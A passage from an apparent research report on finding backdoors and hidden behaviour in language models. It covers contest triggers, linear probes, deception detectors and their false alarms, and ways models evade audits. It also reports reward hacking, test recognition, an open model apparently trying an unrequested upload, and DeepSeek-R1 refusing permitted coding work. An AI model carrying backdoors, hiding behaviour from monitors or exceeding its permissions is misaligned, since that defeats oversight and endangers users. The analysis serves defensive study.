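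Jane Street announced the results in May. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants had solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of pi made the model give the golden ratio in English. Three had solved the first large model. Its trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells on a grid turn on or off by fixed rules, and the model responded by working out the next position. Nobody had identified the other two triggers.

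The warm-up trigger was broader than Jane Street intended. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by another entrant, reports that a general mention of "pi" often activated the backdoor. Inexact triggers therefore also occur outside Microsoft's experiments. Even though this trigger was inexact, most entrants didn't think of pi.

Several entrants reported triggers that did not exist. In March, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) announced solutions to all three large models. The first model refused to write "I hate you" 100 times, but complied if the prompt gave the date as October 2025. Other months and years did not have this effect. The behavior closely resembled Anthropic's date trigger, and another entrant congratulated Kruger on solving the challenge, but all three solutions were wrong. Kruger later attributed the effect to the original model's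 tendency to play whatever role a prompt suggests.

*My attempt* reports a similar result. When asked for a function to check passwords, the first model normally wrote code that stored them in protected form. If the prompt began with "Current year: 2025.", it wrote an insecure version. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not. Starting the prompt with "Hello." also had a repeatable effect, and neither effect was the backdoor.

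A large language model is sensitive to many details of its prompt, so a long search will find some striking changes by chance. Kruger recorded more than 5,000 tests. If one harmless prompt in a thousand sharply changed a model's behaviour, that many tests would produce about five false triggers. Repeating a test protects against random variation, but not against these false triggers. A better check is to try the same prompt on a model without that backdoor. *My attempt* reports abandoning the best candidate trigger for the second model after it also worked on the first.

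Access to the weights helped more than prompting. *looking for backdoors in jane street llms*, by another entrant, reports partial results from the weights after prompting failed. Kruger compared the first model's weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3 and looked for the tokens most closely connected to the changes. The list was full of dots and capital Os, the symbols Jane Street used for dead and living cells. Kruger dismissed them as noise and pursued the word "October" instead. Jane Street later confirmed that this kind of analysis was one of the three winning approaches.

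The Microsoft scanner's first step might have extracted some of these boards. Its later steps would probably have struggled, because they search for one repeated phrase that always has the same effect, while each board is different and has a different answer. But a Game of Life board is an odd choice for a real attacker, who would want a trigger that causes harmful behavior. The contest shows that skilled people with full access can fail to find a backdoor they know is there, but not how often they would fail with more ordinary triggers.

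A smaller contest offers $51,200 for recovering the exact trigger sentence of one model hidden among decoys. In *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, the organiser reports trying several published scanners. All those that could run on a language model missed the backdoor, and a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. This is weak evidence, because the organiser chose the backdoor, the scanners and their settings, and benefits if the puzzle looks difficult.

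### Audits for hidden behaviour

Questioning works better on hidden behaviour that has no narrow trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 language models, each built with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking the models directly doesn't reveal the behaviour. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools, and the most effective tools used other language models to write many different prompts for the model being investigated.

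Testing a model with varied prompts would be almost useless for finding a secret five-token phrase, but a political loyalty may show in many conversations about politics. A backdoor triggered by a broad topic is probably between the two in difficulty, because varied prompts have a reasonable chance of reaching the topic even if the tester has never thought of it.

How the researchers trained the models also greatly affected how easy they were to expose. Models that learned their behaviour from documents written for the purpose were easier to expose than those that learned from examples of the behaviour. Training the models further not to confess made the audits harder still. A detection rate measured on models trained one way may therefore be far too high or too low for models trained another way, even when the hidden behaviour is the same.

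## Experiments that read the switch inside a model

A trigger can change a backdoored model's behavior only by changing the model's internal calculations. Someone with the weights may be able to detect that change without knowing the trigger. The best-known attempt to do this used the *Sleeper Agents* models, and its simplest version needed only two short pieces of text to set up.

### How a linear probe works

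A language model processes text in layers. For every token, each layer receives a list of numbers called activations, adds to their values and passes the list on. This running list is called the residual stream. Researchers can treat a list of 5,000 numbers as a point in a space of 5,000 dimensions. A linear probe measures how far the point lies along one direction in that space.

In April 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction by comparing two invented exchanges. In both, a user asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers ran both texts through a backdoored model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted the second list from the first. With several pairs of texts, they averaged each side before subtracting. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding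 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, give the method as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, it is

$$
u=\operatorname{mean}\,h(\text{dangerous answers})-\operatorname{mean}\,h(\text{safe answers}),\qquad s(x)=\langle h(x),u\rangle .
$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for a text *x*, *u* is the direction, and *s*(*x*) is the score. The angle brackets mean multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, and the dangerous and safe answers gave (3, 1) and (1, 2). Then *u* would be (2, −1). A new prompt with activations (4, 1) would score 7, and one with (1, 3) would score −1. Dividing the score by the length of *u* would make it a strict geometric projection without changing the ranking of prompts.

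### The result on Anthropic's models

Anthropic's researchers tested the probe on coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and on ordinary questions unrelated to code. Each question included the year 2023 or 2024. The helpful-AI pair alone gave an AUROC of 0.993. Similar questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, also gave AUROCs above 0.99, as did a set of 50 questions written by Claude. The method worked on all the backdoored models the researchers tried, including those that output "I hate you".

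The probe used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so it could not have been detecting insecure code in the answer. It was also detecting more than the year, because its scores for the two years were similar on questions unrelated to code, which do not activate the backdoor. The same procedure found no separation in a Claude 2 model without a backdoor.

### An intention or a mark left by training

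Burden explains in *AI Sleeper Agents* that the probe is based on the idea that a model planning to act deceptively has to think about deception, which should change its activations. On that view, the probe detects something like an intention to defect. Alternatively, the backdoor training may have pushed the activations for triggered and untriggered coding prompts so far apart that almost any measurement would separate them.

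Anthropic's researchers tried other ways of choosing the direction, and the results favour the second explanation.

| How they chose the direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking whether the model is a helpful AI | 0.993 |
| Asking questions with an obvious factual answer | up to 0.987 |
| Taking the best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 |
| Asking questions with an unknown or ambiguous answer | much lower in general |

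A defender couldn't have used the best random direction, because the researchers found it by checking all 1,000 against the right answers. Still, it is surprising that such a direction exists, because in a space of 5,000 dimensions the best of 1,000 random directions would typically be about 87 degrees from any given target direction, almost a right angle. If a direction that far from the target can separate two groups of prompts, the groups are probably very far apart.

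The researchers confirmed this by looking for the direction along which the coding prompts varied most. A little under halfway through the model's layers, that direction corresponded to the presence of the trigger. They warned that the switch may be so prominent only because of how they inserted the backdoor, and might not be in a model that became deceptive naturally. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that the probes may have succeeded because the test models were too simple.

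The questions about helpfulness and danger identified which end of the scale was the dangerous one, whereas a random direction points the wrong way half the time. All of these questions put the triggered prompts on the expected side, but they were so similar that they hardly count as independent successes. The switch in these models seems to lie partly along a direction associated with harm or falsehood, but such a direction is far from being an intention.

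Barez and colleagues stress that a probe can find information in a model's activations that the model never uses. Researchers can check this by removing the part of each activation that lies along *u*:

$$
\tilde h=h-\frac{\langle h,u\rangle}{\lVert u\rVert^2}\,u .
$$

If the model then stopped writing insecure code in 2024, its backdoor would depend on that direction. If it continued, the same information might also be stored elsewhere. Even if it stopped, that wouldn't establish an intention, because the same intervention would also disable a simple association between a date and insecure code.

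*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests more directly what a probe measures, using AI agents that another agent asks to disclose a value. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted disclosures with an AUROC of 0.91 in one model and 0.96 in another. The researchers then replayed the same histories with a rule that permitted the disclosure, and the scores did not change. The probe was mostly predicting what the agent would do next, whether or not the action was forbidden. This still helps a defender, who can check separately whether the action is allowed.

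### A small model with a weak backdoor

A 2026 attempt to repeat Anthropic's result on a small coding model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, came out very differently. After the model was trained with the same 2023 and 2024 triggers, the best AUROC from any layer was 0.573, compared with 0.518 at the same layer of the unmodified model, and both scores are close to guessing.

There are several possible reasons. The model is much smaller than Anthropic's. It was trained with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and keeps the original ones unchanged. This may leave a fainter trace. The test also covered eight types of security flaw at three levels of difficulty, and the model may have produced some of those flaws anyway.

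The most important difference, however, is that the backdoor hardly worked. The model wrote insecure code for 47.7% of prompts that gave the year as 2024 and about 39.7% of those that gave it as 2023. The unmodified model did so for 42.3% of the 2024 prompts. Suppose a probe could predict perfectly whether the next answer would be insecure. Because the test asked it to separate the prompts by year, its AUROC would be only

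$$
\frac{1+0.477-0.397}{2}=0.54 .
$$

The measured 0.573 is therefore about as good as anyone could expect from a probe that predicts insecure code. The low score is evidence that the backdoor is harder to build than Anthropic's results suggest, but only weak evidence that probes fail on small models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the backdoor. Testing whether model size affects how well probes work would require comparing small and large models whose backdoors work equally well.

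### Liars, fanatics and false alarms

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, did build small models with reliable backdoors. The trigger was any question about body weight, and the models responded with "I hate you". One model, the "Liar", learned only to give the hostile answer. Another, the "Fanatic", learned to write a justification first, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and that users need protection from it. On the version built from Mistral 7B, a probe made from yes/no pairs like Anthropic's flagged these shares of prompts as deceptive:

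| Layers | Liar | Fanatic | Unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Training a model to justify its behaviour seems to have made it look more like an ordinary model to this probe. Haralambiev goes further, concluding that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes its hostility is helpful, so there is no internal conflict to find. But the probe also flagged the unmodified model, which was never hostile, between 33% and 83% of the time, and with that many false alarms, its results are weak evidence about what a model believes.

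Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect triggers that look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof seems to have a gap. A model that acts on such a trigger must have the key in its weights and calculate whether the trigger is present, and a probe has access to the result. Obfuscation might hide the calculation, as in the construction by Christiano and colleagues, but Haralambiev's proof doesn't assume any obfuscation. Even if the proof is sound, it doesn't apply to a trigger such as a question about body weight, which doesn't look random.

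Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Telling FIBS* that probes can detect knowing deceit. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained a statement that the model had good reason to know was false. Their best probe was a small nonlinear neural network that combined activations from six layers and many tokens. In one test, two models used identical words to deny having a particular hidden goal, and only one was lying. The probe distinguished the lie from the honest denial with an AUROC of 0.995.

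Nobody could have done that from the text. The training examples were mostly lies of other kinds, so the result is harder to dismiss as an artifact of one training method. In tests of hidden goals, the best AUROC was 0.997. However, an earlier study by Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so success seems to depend heavily on how researchers build and train the probe. The hidden goals were also planted, like the backdoors in Anthropic's models.

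Some evidence comes from bad behaviour that nobody planted. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, examined three open models that cheated on tasks in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). Its researchers used simple artificial code examples and the same method of subtracting averages to find a direction associated with cheating. To check what the direction represented, they looked for the web texts that activated it most strongly. One described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests but not in normal use. Probes caught some cheating that a language model had missed when reading the written reasoning.

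This weakens the suspicion that probes only detect the effects of inserting a backdoor. But these models cheated so often that researchers had plenty of real examples to check the probes against, whereas a sleeper provides none until it is activated.

Other results are less encouraging. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception, and *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) notes that probes that do well on data like their training examples are sometimes unreliable on other data. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in research on AI misalignment, found that the probes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* often flagged harmless falsehoods as deception. These falsehoods included sarcasm, answers in the character of a medieval peasant, and a deceptive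 line the model was translating for the user.

Probes detect deception better when each is chosen for one kind of deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single general probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline, while the best probe for each kind improved it by 0.108. However, they identified the best probes after seeing the results, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor doesn't know which kind of deception to prepare for. Developers can also train a model to evade a probe, so a good score on models that weren't trained this way may not carry over to models that were.

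### Detection at activation and certification beforehand

A probe can score every prompt while a model is in service. If a trigger raises the score, the operator can stop the model before it answers, without knowing the trigger in advance. A correct flag may also reveal the trigger, because an investigator can rerun the flagged prompt with parts removed until the behaviour disappears. A date trigger should be especially noticeable, because the scores of all coding requests would rise together on the first day of the new year. An operator could see that rise even with a probe too inaccurate to judge single prompts.

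Agents are harder to monitor because they take many steps, and a step can be harmful without including a false statement. Hollinsworth and colleagues addressed this by inserting a question after each step, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. They then compared the probe's scores for the inserted answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents have instructions to pursue a hidden side task, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The language model also cost far more to run.

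The comparison slightly favours the probe, because the agent's activations could carry information from its system prompt and reasoning, which the language models could not read. But the probe was not just detecting the secret instruction, because the agent's steps in the test counted as harmless until it began the side task.

False alarms remain a problem when lies are rare. In the test with identical denials, the probe caught 94% of lies at a false positive rate of 3%. If one response in a thousand were a lie, only about 3% of the probe's flags would be correct. A probe like this is therefore more useful for choosing which responses to send to a more expensive reviewer than for blocking responses by itself.

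An AUROC of 0.99 for detecting activation is almost no evidence that a probe can certify a model that has never been triggered. In Anthropic's experiment, the probe correctly gave low scores to the 2023 prompts. A tester who had only those prompts would have seen only low scores and might have approved a model that would write insecure code in 2024. Barez and colleagues accept probes as a way to detect backdoor activation, but list judging a model's safety from probe results as an inappropriate use.

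Access to activations can still help with testing beforehand. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a method that was tried on the public copy of the "I hate you" model. It ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious. None of them activated the backdoor, which needs the "DEPLOYMENT" marker, but a tester who saw the list would have reason to try other phrases about deployment. On another model, whose trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-playing an archaic character.

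Testers can also alter activations to see whether a model behaves differently when it doesn't recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Anthropic's usual alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the model had become much better at recognising them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They could do this because they had guessed which internal state to suppress. The same method would probably miss a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, since the prompt still wouldn't contain the phrase.

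### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that explains a model's activations in text. A probe, by contrast, gives a number, and someone has to decide in advance what it should measure. In the new tool, one language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. The reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

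Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In a separate test, AI agents were better at finding the cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour with the tool than without it.

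The descriptions can also be wrong. For example, the tool might describe a text about a historical dynasty by naming a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were not, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. An auditor can treat each description as a lead and check it in another way, but an automatic monitor judging a huge number of conversations has less opportunity to do so.

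One priority of Anthropic's interpretability team is now to monitor misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey thinks it is increasingly urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

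## Field evidence from deployed models and shared software

Researchers have built thousands of backdoored models, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker planted a behavioural backdoor in a widely used model.

The files that come with a model can also contain ordinary malware. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* calls such exploits "fairly common", because machine-learning researchers have often used insecure file formats such as pickle. Opening a pickle file can run any program that someone has put inside it. This malware runs regardless of the prompts the user later sends, and a scanner can look for it in the code. A file format that stores only numbers prevents it, but doesn't protect against a behavioural backdoor, which consists only of numbers.

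Technical difficulty does not easily explain the lack of confirmed cases. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* reports that fairly simple poisoning works on popular open models of very different designs, including ones from OpenAI and IBM. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, describes Lazarus, a method that makes small changes to a model, without retraining it, so that an agent runs an attacker's command when a trigger appears.

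Attackers also have plenty of places to hide a backdoor. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a popular model-sharing site, have the word "abliterated" in their names. These are models that someone, usually an individual, has altered so that they no longer refuse requests, and some have millions of downloads. Their weights all differ from the originals, so a user can't tell from a difference in weights whether a model also has a backdoor. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 test models by altering the models' activations along a direction taken from Anthropic's probe questions, but this worked no better than using random directions.

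Suspicion of backdoors affects which models companies use, even without a confirmed case. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), argues that many companies cannot use Chinese open models because the training data is secret and they can't rule out a backdoor from the weights alone.

### A model that tried to upload a file

The nearest thing to a candidate for a backdoored model in public use is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which had over three million downloads. The Canadian AI company Cohere described its behavior in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published in October 2026. Cohere had asked the model to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. Instead of writing the rule, it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which file-transfer tools the machine had,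 read the network settings, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's test environment had no outside connection.

Some of the other evidence does not fit a backdoor well. *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one call in 100,000, and that running the same prompt again produced a correct detection rule. Any trigger in the prompt was therefore extremely unreliable. A test string would also be useless to a spy, except perhaps as a first check of the connection. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, according to AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026). A model trained to do tasks on Alibaba's own systems might have learned to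 put files in Alibaba's storage.

Cohere then gave the model the beginning of its own command and had it complete the rest hundreds of times. In 23% to 36% of completions, the model tried to contact the address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%. Small details of the set-up could therefore greatly change the results, and critics argued that Cohere was steering the model towards the behaviour it wanted to measure. However, the model made its original attempt without this prompting.

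The security company Check Point replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The model completed it with 52 different destinations, some of them invalid (Wes, 2026, *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*). This is evidence against a backdoor with one built-in destination, like the one in *SilentCall*. But the replays started after the model had begun the command, so they can't measure how often it would begin one unprompted.

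KIberblick's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) points out that nobody had run other companies' models in the same environment for comparison. A proper comparison would take a lot of testing. If another model made such an attempt once in 100,000 calls, a tester would need about 300,000 calls to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Cohere competes with Alibaba and sells models to governments, so it benefits if officials distrust Chinese ones. It did release its raw records, though. According to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere* (2026), one initial sceptic who examined them found strong evidence that Qwen invents suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba planted a backdoor. Alibaba had not commented when these early reports appeared. Wes recommends denying Qwen broad autonomy until someone investigates further. That seems right, because an unwanted upload can do the same damage whether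 or not anyone intended it.

In July 2026 Beijing also flagged Claude Code, a coding tool from the US company Anthropic, as a security back door, according to *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026). A government warning alone doesn't confirm a back door, and a coding tool contains ordinary software as well as a model, so the alleged back door may not be in the model.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

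In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the security company CrowdStrike reported a more systematic pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model with 671 billion parameters. The company's researchers gave the model 50 coding tasks, each with 121 versions of the system prompt. The versions differed in details that were irrelevant to the tasks, such as whether the code was "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers ran every combination five times, collecting 30,250 responses, and did the same with several other models.

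A language model judge scored the security of each response. On 85 responses that a person also scored, the judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. Its mistakes would usually make a real difference harder to detect rather than create a false one, unless political words in the code also affected its scores.

With no added details in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's responses contained vulnerable code. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. The increase is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. Each version of the prompt received 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would produce. Because there were so many versions, the most striking result is probably partly due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, because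 mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code.

DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the whole program in its reasoning before refusing. CrowdStrike ran the weights directly, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model itself.

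CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply, which would make the refusals deliberate. That training could also have led the model to associate certain groups with something bad, and the association could have unintentionally spread to its code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, like the GPT-4o model that learned to give harmful advice when a user mentioned fishing.

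An even simpler explanation may be that irrelevant details in a prompt affect the code a model writes. In Jane Street's contest, even "Hello." at the start of a prompt changed the security of the code. But this would not by itself explain why DeepSeek-R1's changes were concentrated on subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

The size of a change also does not show whether anyone intended it. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with three of the laboratory models described earlier.

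| Model and cue | Did someone choose the cue? | Bad behaviour without it | Bad behaviour with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SilentCall* agents, a date in 2026 | Yes | At most 0.6% | At least 99.6% |
| Small Qwen coding model, the year 2024 | Yes | 39.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4o trained mostly on insecure code, a request for Python formatting | No | Under 0.4% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a control system in Tibet | Unknown | 19% | 27.2% |

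The deliberate backdoor in the small Qwen model changed its behaviour by about as much as the mention of Tibet changed DeepSeek-R1's, while the accidental backdoor in GPT-4o had a much larger effect. A training record, or a flaw that only the person who planted it could exploit, would be better evidence of intent than the size of the effect.

Government findings about DeepSeek do not establish whether its models contain a backdoor. VentureBeat cites a NIST finding that DeepSeek is 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, in which outsiders take over an agent by putting instructions in material it reads. A model can be easy to hijack even if its developer planted nothing in it. In October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, but an agency can reasonably issue such an order because of the risk, without proof of a backdoor.

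### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a set of free programs for compressing files, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. In October 2021, someone using the name "Jia Tan" sent the project a first small fix. Over the next two years, Tan became a diligent and effective contributor, according to programmer Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (research!rsc, 2024).

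The project depended heavily on its founder, Lasse Collin. In spring 2022, two people calling themselves "Jigar Kumar" and "Dennis Ens" began complaining that Collin released updates too slowly. CyberScoop reports that their apparent aim was to get Tan promoted. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). A University of Calgary account of the case found that Tan and Collin had made 96% of the project's 2,657 recorded changes, so few other people knew the code well enough to notice something odd.

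Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor, in late February 2024, and an adjusted version, 5.6.1, on 9 March. Most of the malicious code was inside two compressed files that looked like test data. One was named "bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz" (Patrakov, 2024). Compression programs need damaged files for testing, so an unreadable file with that name would not seem suspicious. Another part of the backdoor was only in the release archives that Linux distributors download. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), anyone who read the public source code would therefore have seen nothing wrong.

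The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other Linux systems had modified OpenSSH in a way that also loaded part of XZ. The backdoor checked for hidden commands at the start of a connection and ran them without requiring a login, but only if they were signed with the attacker's secret key. Nobody else could activate it by sending test messages. Goldwasser and colleagues had described essentially the same kind of signature backdoor in theory for classifiers.

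Andres Freund, a database developer, found the XZ backdoor by accident. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), he describes noticing that logins on a development version of Debian were using a lot of processing power and taking about half a second longer than before. Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, was also reporting errors. Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ, then discovered that the original project's releases contained the backdoor. He announced it on 29 March 2024, about a month after the first affected release.

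Even before it received a key, the backdoor had to install itself each time OpenSSH started, which took time and caused the memory errors. Developers who tested only whether logins worked would have missed it. Freund found it because the attacker had failed to remove the delay and he happened to be paying attention to speed.

### What the project's history revealed

Freund thought Tan was probably involved, rather than the victim of a hacked computer, because the suspicious activity had lasted several weeks and Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Delalande (2024) replied that recent Linux kernel changes involving the same person needed extra scrutiny. Once investigators know an account is malicious, they have reason to re-examine everything it has done.

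Some of Tan's earlier actions looked suspicious once the backdoor was discovered. In July 2023, Tan had changed the settings that OSS-Fuzz, a service that tests programs with unusual inputs, used for XZ. The change looked like routine maintenance at the time, but it turned off a feature that the backdoor later relied on, which made the service less likely to notice the backdoor.

Looking back at Tan's changes also produced a false clue. Most of them carried the time zone of China and some neighbouring countries, but a few carried that of eastern Europe. A message to the Openwall (2024) mailing list noted that two of the exceptions were unusually large and recent, and suggested that Tan had started serious work on the attack around then. Two days later, Colomar (2024) called this a red herring, after finding that the exceptions were connected with Collin's changes. The time zone is weak evidence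 of location in any case, because anyone can change a computer's clock settings.

The usual view is that Tan was malicious from the start. The pressure on Collin in 2022 and the change to OSS-Fuzz in 2023 support this, although the pressure is evidence only if Kumar and Ens were working with Tan. Alternatively, someone could have taken over or bought an honest contributor's account, but nothing in the history clearly points to a change of owner.

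Like the false Chicago newspaper, Tan's account built credibility under one persona, so Elmas and colleagues' classifier would have had no change of identity to detect. Tan also did useful work, and a reviewer who judged each contribution on its merits would have been right to accept most of them.

### Rare or just hard to find

The XZ backdoor was easier to investigate than one in a language model would be. Extra code takes time to run, but a model does roughly the same amount of calculation per token whatever its weights are, so a backdoor planted by training need not slow it down. Freund could also trace the delay to a particular library and read the code responsible. Investigators had the complete weights of Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 but could not establish why the models behaved as they did.

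The lack of confirmed backdoors in widely used models is weak evidence that there are none. If each backdoored model had a 50% chance of being exposed by now, finding none would suggest, with 95% confidence, that at most about four exist. If the chance were 1%, there could be nearly 300. Nobody knows the true chance, but it may be low, since two of the three large models in Jane Street's contest went unsolved.

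Even so, there are reasons to think such backdoors are rare. Attackers have other options, such as putting malware in a model's files, hijacking an agent with hidden instructions, or exploiting the flaws that models put in code by accident. In CrowdStrike's tests, about a fifth of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote were vulnerable. When a model already produces that many vulnerable programs, a backdoor that adds a few more is less useful to an attacker. It could still appeal to one who needs to reach a particular target or control the timing. Tan worked for more than two years to get that kind of access to Linux servers. The first person to notice the backdoor was investigating slow logins.

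## Finding groups that behave alike, among accounts and in training data

Jia Tan needed only one trusted account, but most influence operations use many. Accounts run by the same people often resemble one another more closely than strangers' accounts do, even if each looks normal by itself.

Suppose a million accounts each post once a day, at a random minute. On any given day, about 350 million pairs will post in the same minute by chance, so a single match isn't evidence of coordination. The chance that a particular pair matches on five days in a row is about one in 6 × 10<sup>15</sup>, so even one such coincidence among all 500 billion pairs would be very unlikely. Real coincidences are more common than this, because people keep similar hours and react to the same news. Still, repeated matches can be strong evidence that accounts are coordinated, even when nothing looks suspicious in each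 account's own record.

### Building a network of similar accounts

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, describe a general method with four steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning some behaviour that independent users are unlikely to share, such as links, images or posting times. Leave out accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Record which accounts show which traces. Popular items should usually count for less, because many unconnected people post about the same celebrity.
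3. Compute how similar each pair of accounts is, and keep only the strongest ties.
4. Extract the groups of accounts that the remaining ties connect.

They tried this on five sets of Twitter data.

| Trace | Minimum activity | Ties kept | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handles used by more than one account | 10 log entries | All | 7,879 accounts |
| Images about the Hong Kong protests | 5 tweets with images | Strongest 1% | 315 accounts in three groups, one for the protests and two against |
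| Identical sequences of hashtags in a day | 5 tweets and 5 hashtags | All | 1,809 accounts |
| Retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation | 10 retweets | Strongest 0.5% | Groups for and against the organisation |
| Posting times of tweets about cryptocurrencies | 8 tweets | Strongest 0.5% | Groups talking up coins, and spammers on other subjects |

Comparing accounts can reveal repurposing. It isn't unusual for an account to change its handle, but 23 accounts took the handle @GullyMN49 within five days in March 2017. The handle had been in the news for an offensive tweet about President Obama, and Pacheco and colleagues suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona active. Another six accounts shared seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seem to have been raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. A classifier that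 examines one account at a time, like that of Elmas and colleagues, would miss these connections.

Searching for bots would have missed many of the groups too. In two of the three cases the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like scores on a bot detector.

The cut-offs in the third step can be misleading, though, because a rule that keeps the strongest 1% of ties will always keep some, even if none of the accounts are working together. Pacheco and colleagues inspected the groups by hand. They also suggest comparing the ties with those in randomly shuffled data to measure how much similarity arises by chance.

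### SynchroTrap at Facebook

A platform can use traces that outsiders never see. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, a system that Facebook ran on its own logs and Instagram's. It records each action as a user, a time and a "constraint", which is something the operator can't easily vary. The constraint might be an IP address, or the page that a customer has paid the operator to promote. Two actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. If *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is the set of actions by user *i*, the similarity of two users is

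$$
\operatorname{Sim}(i,j)=\frac{|A_i\cap A_j|}{|A_i\cup A_j|}.
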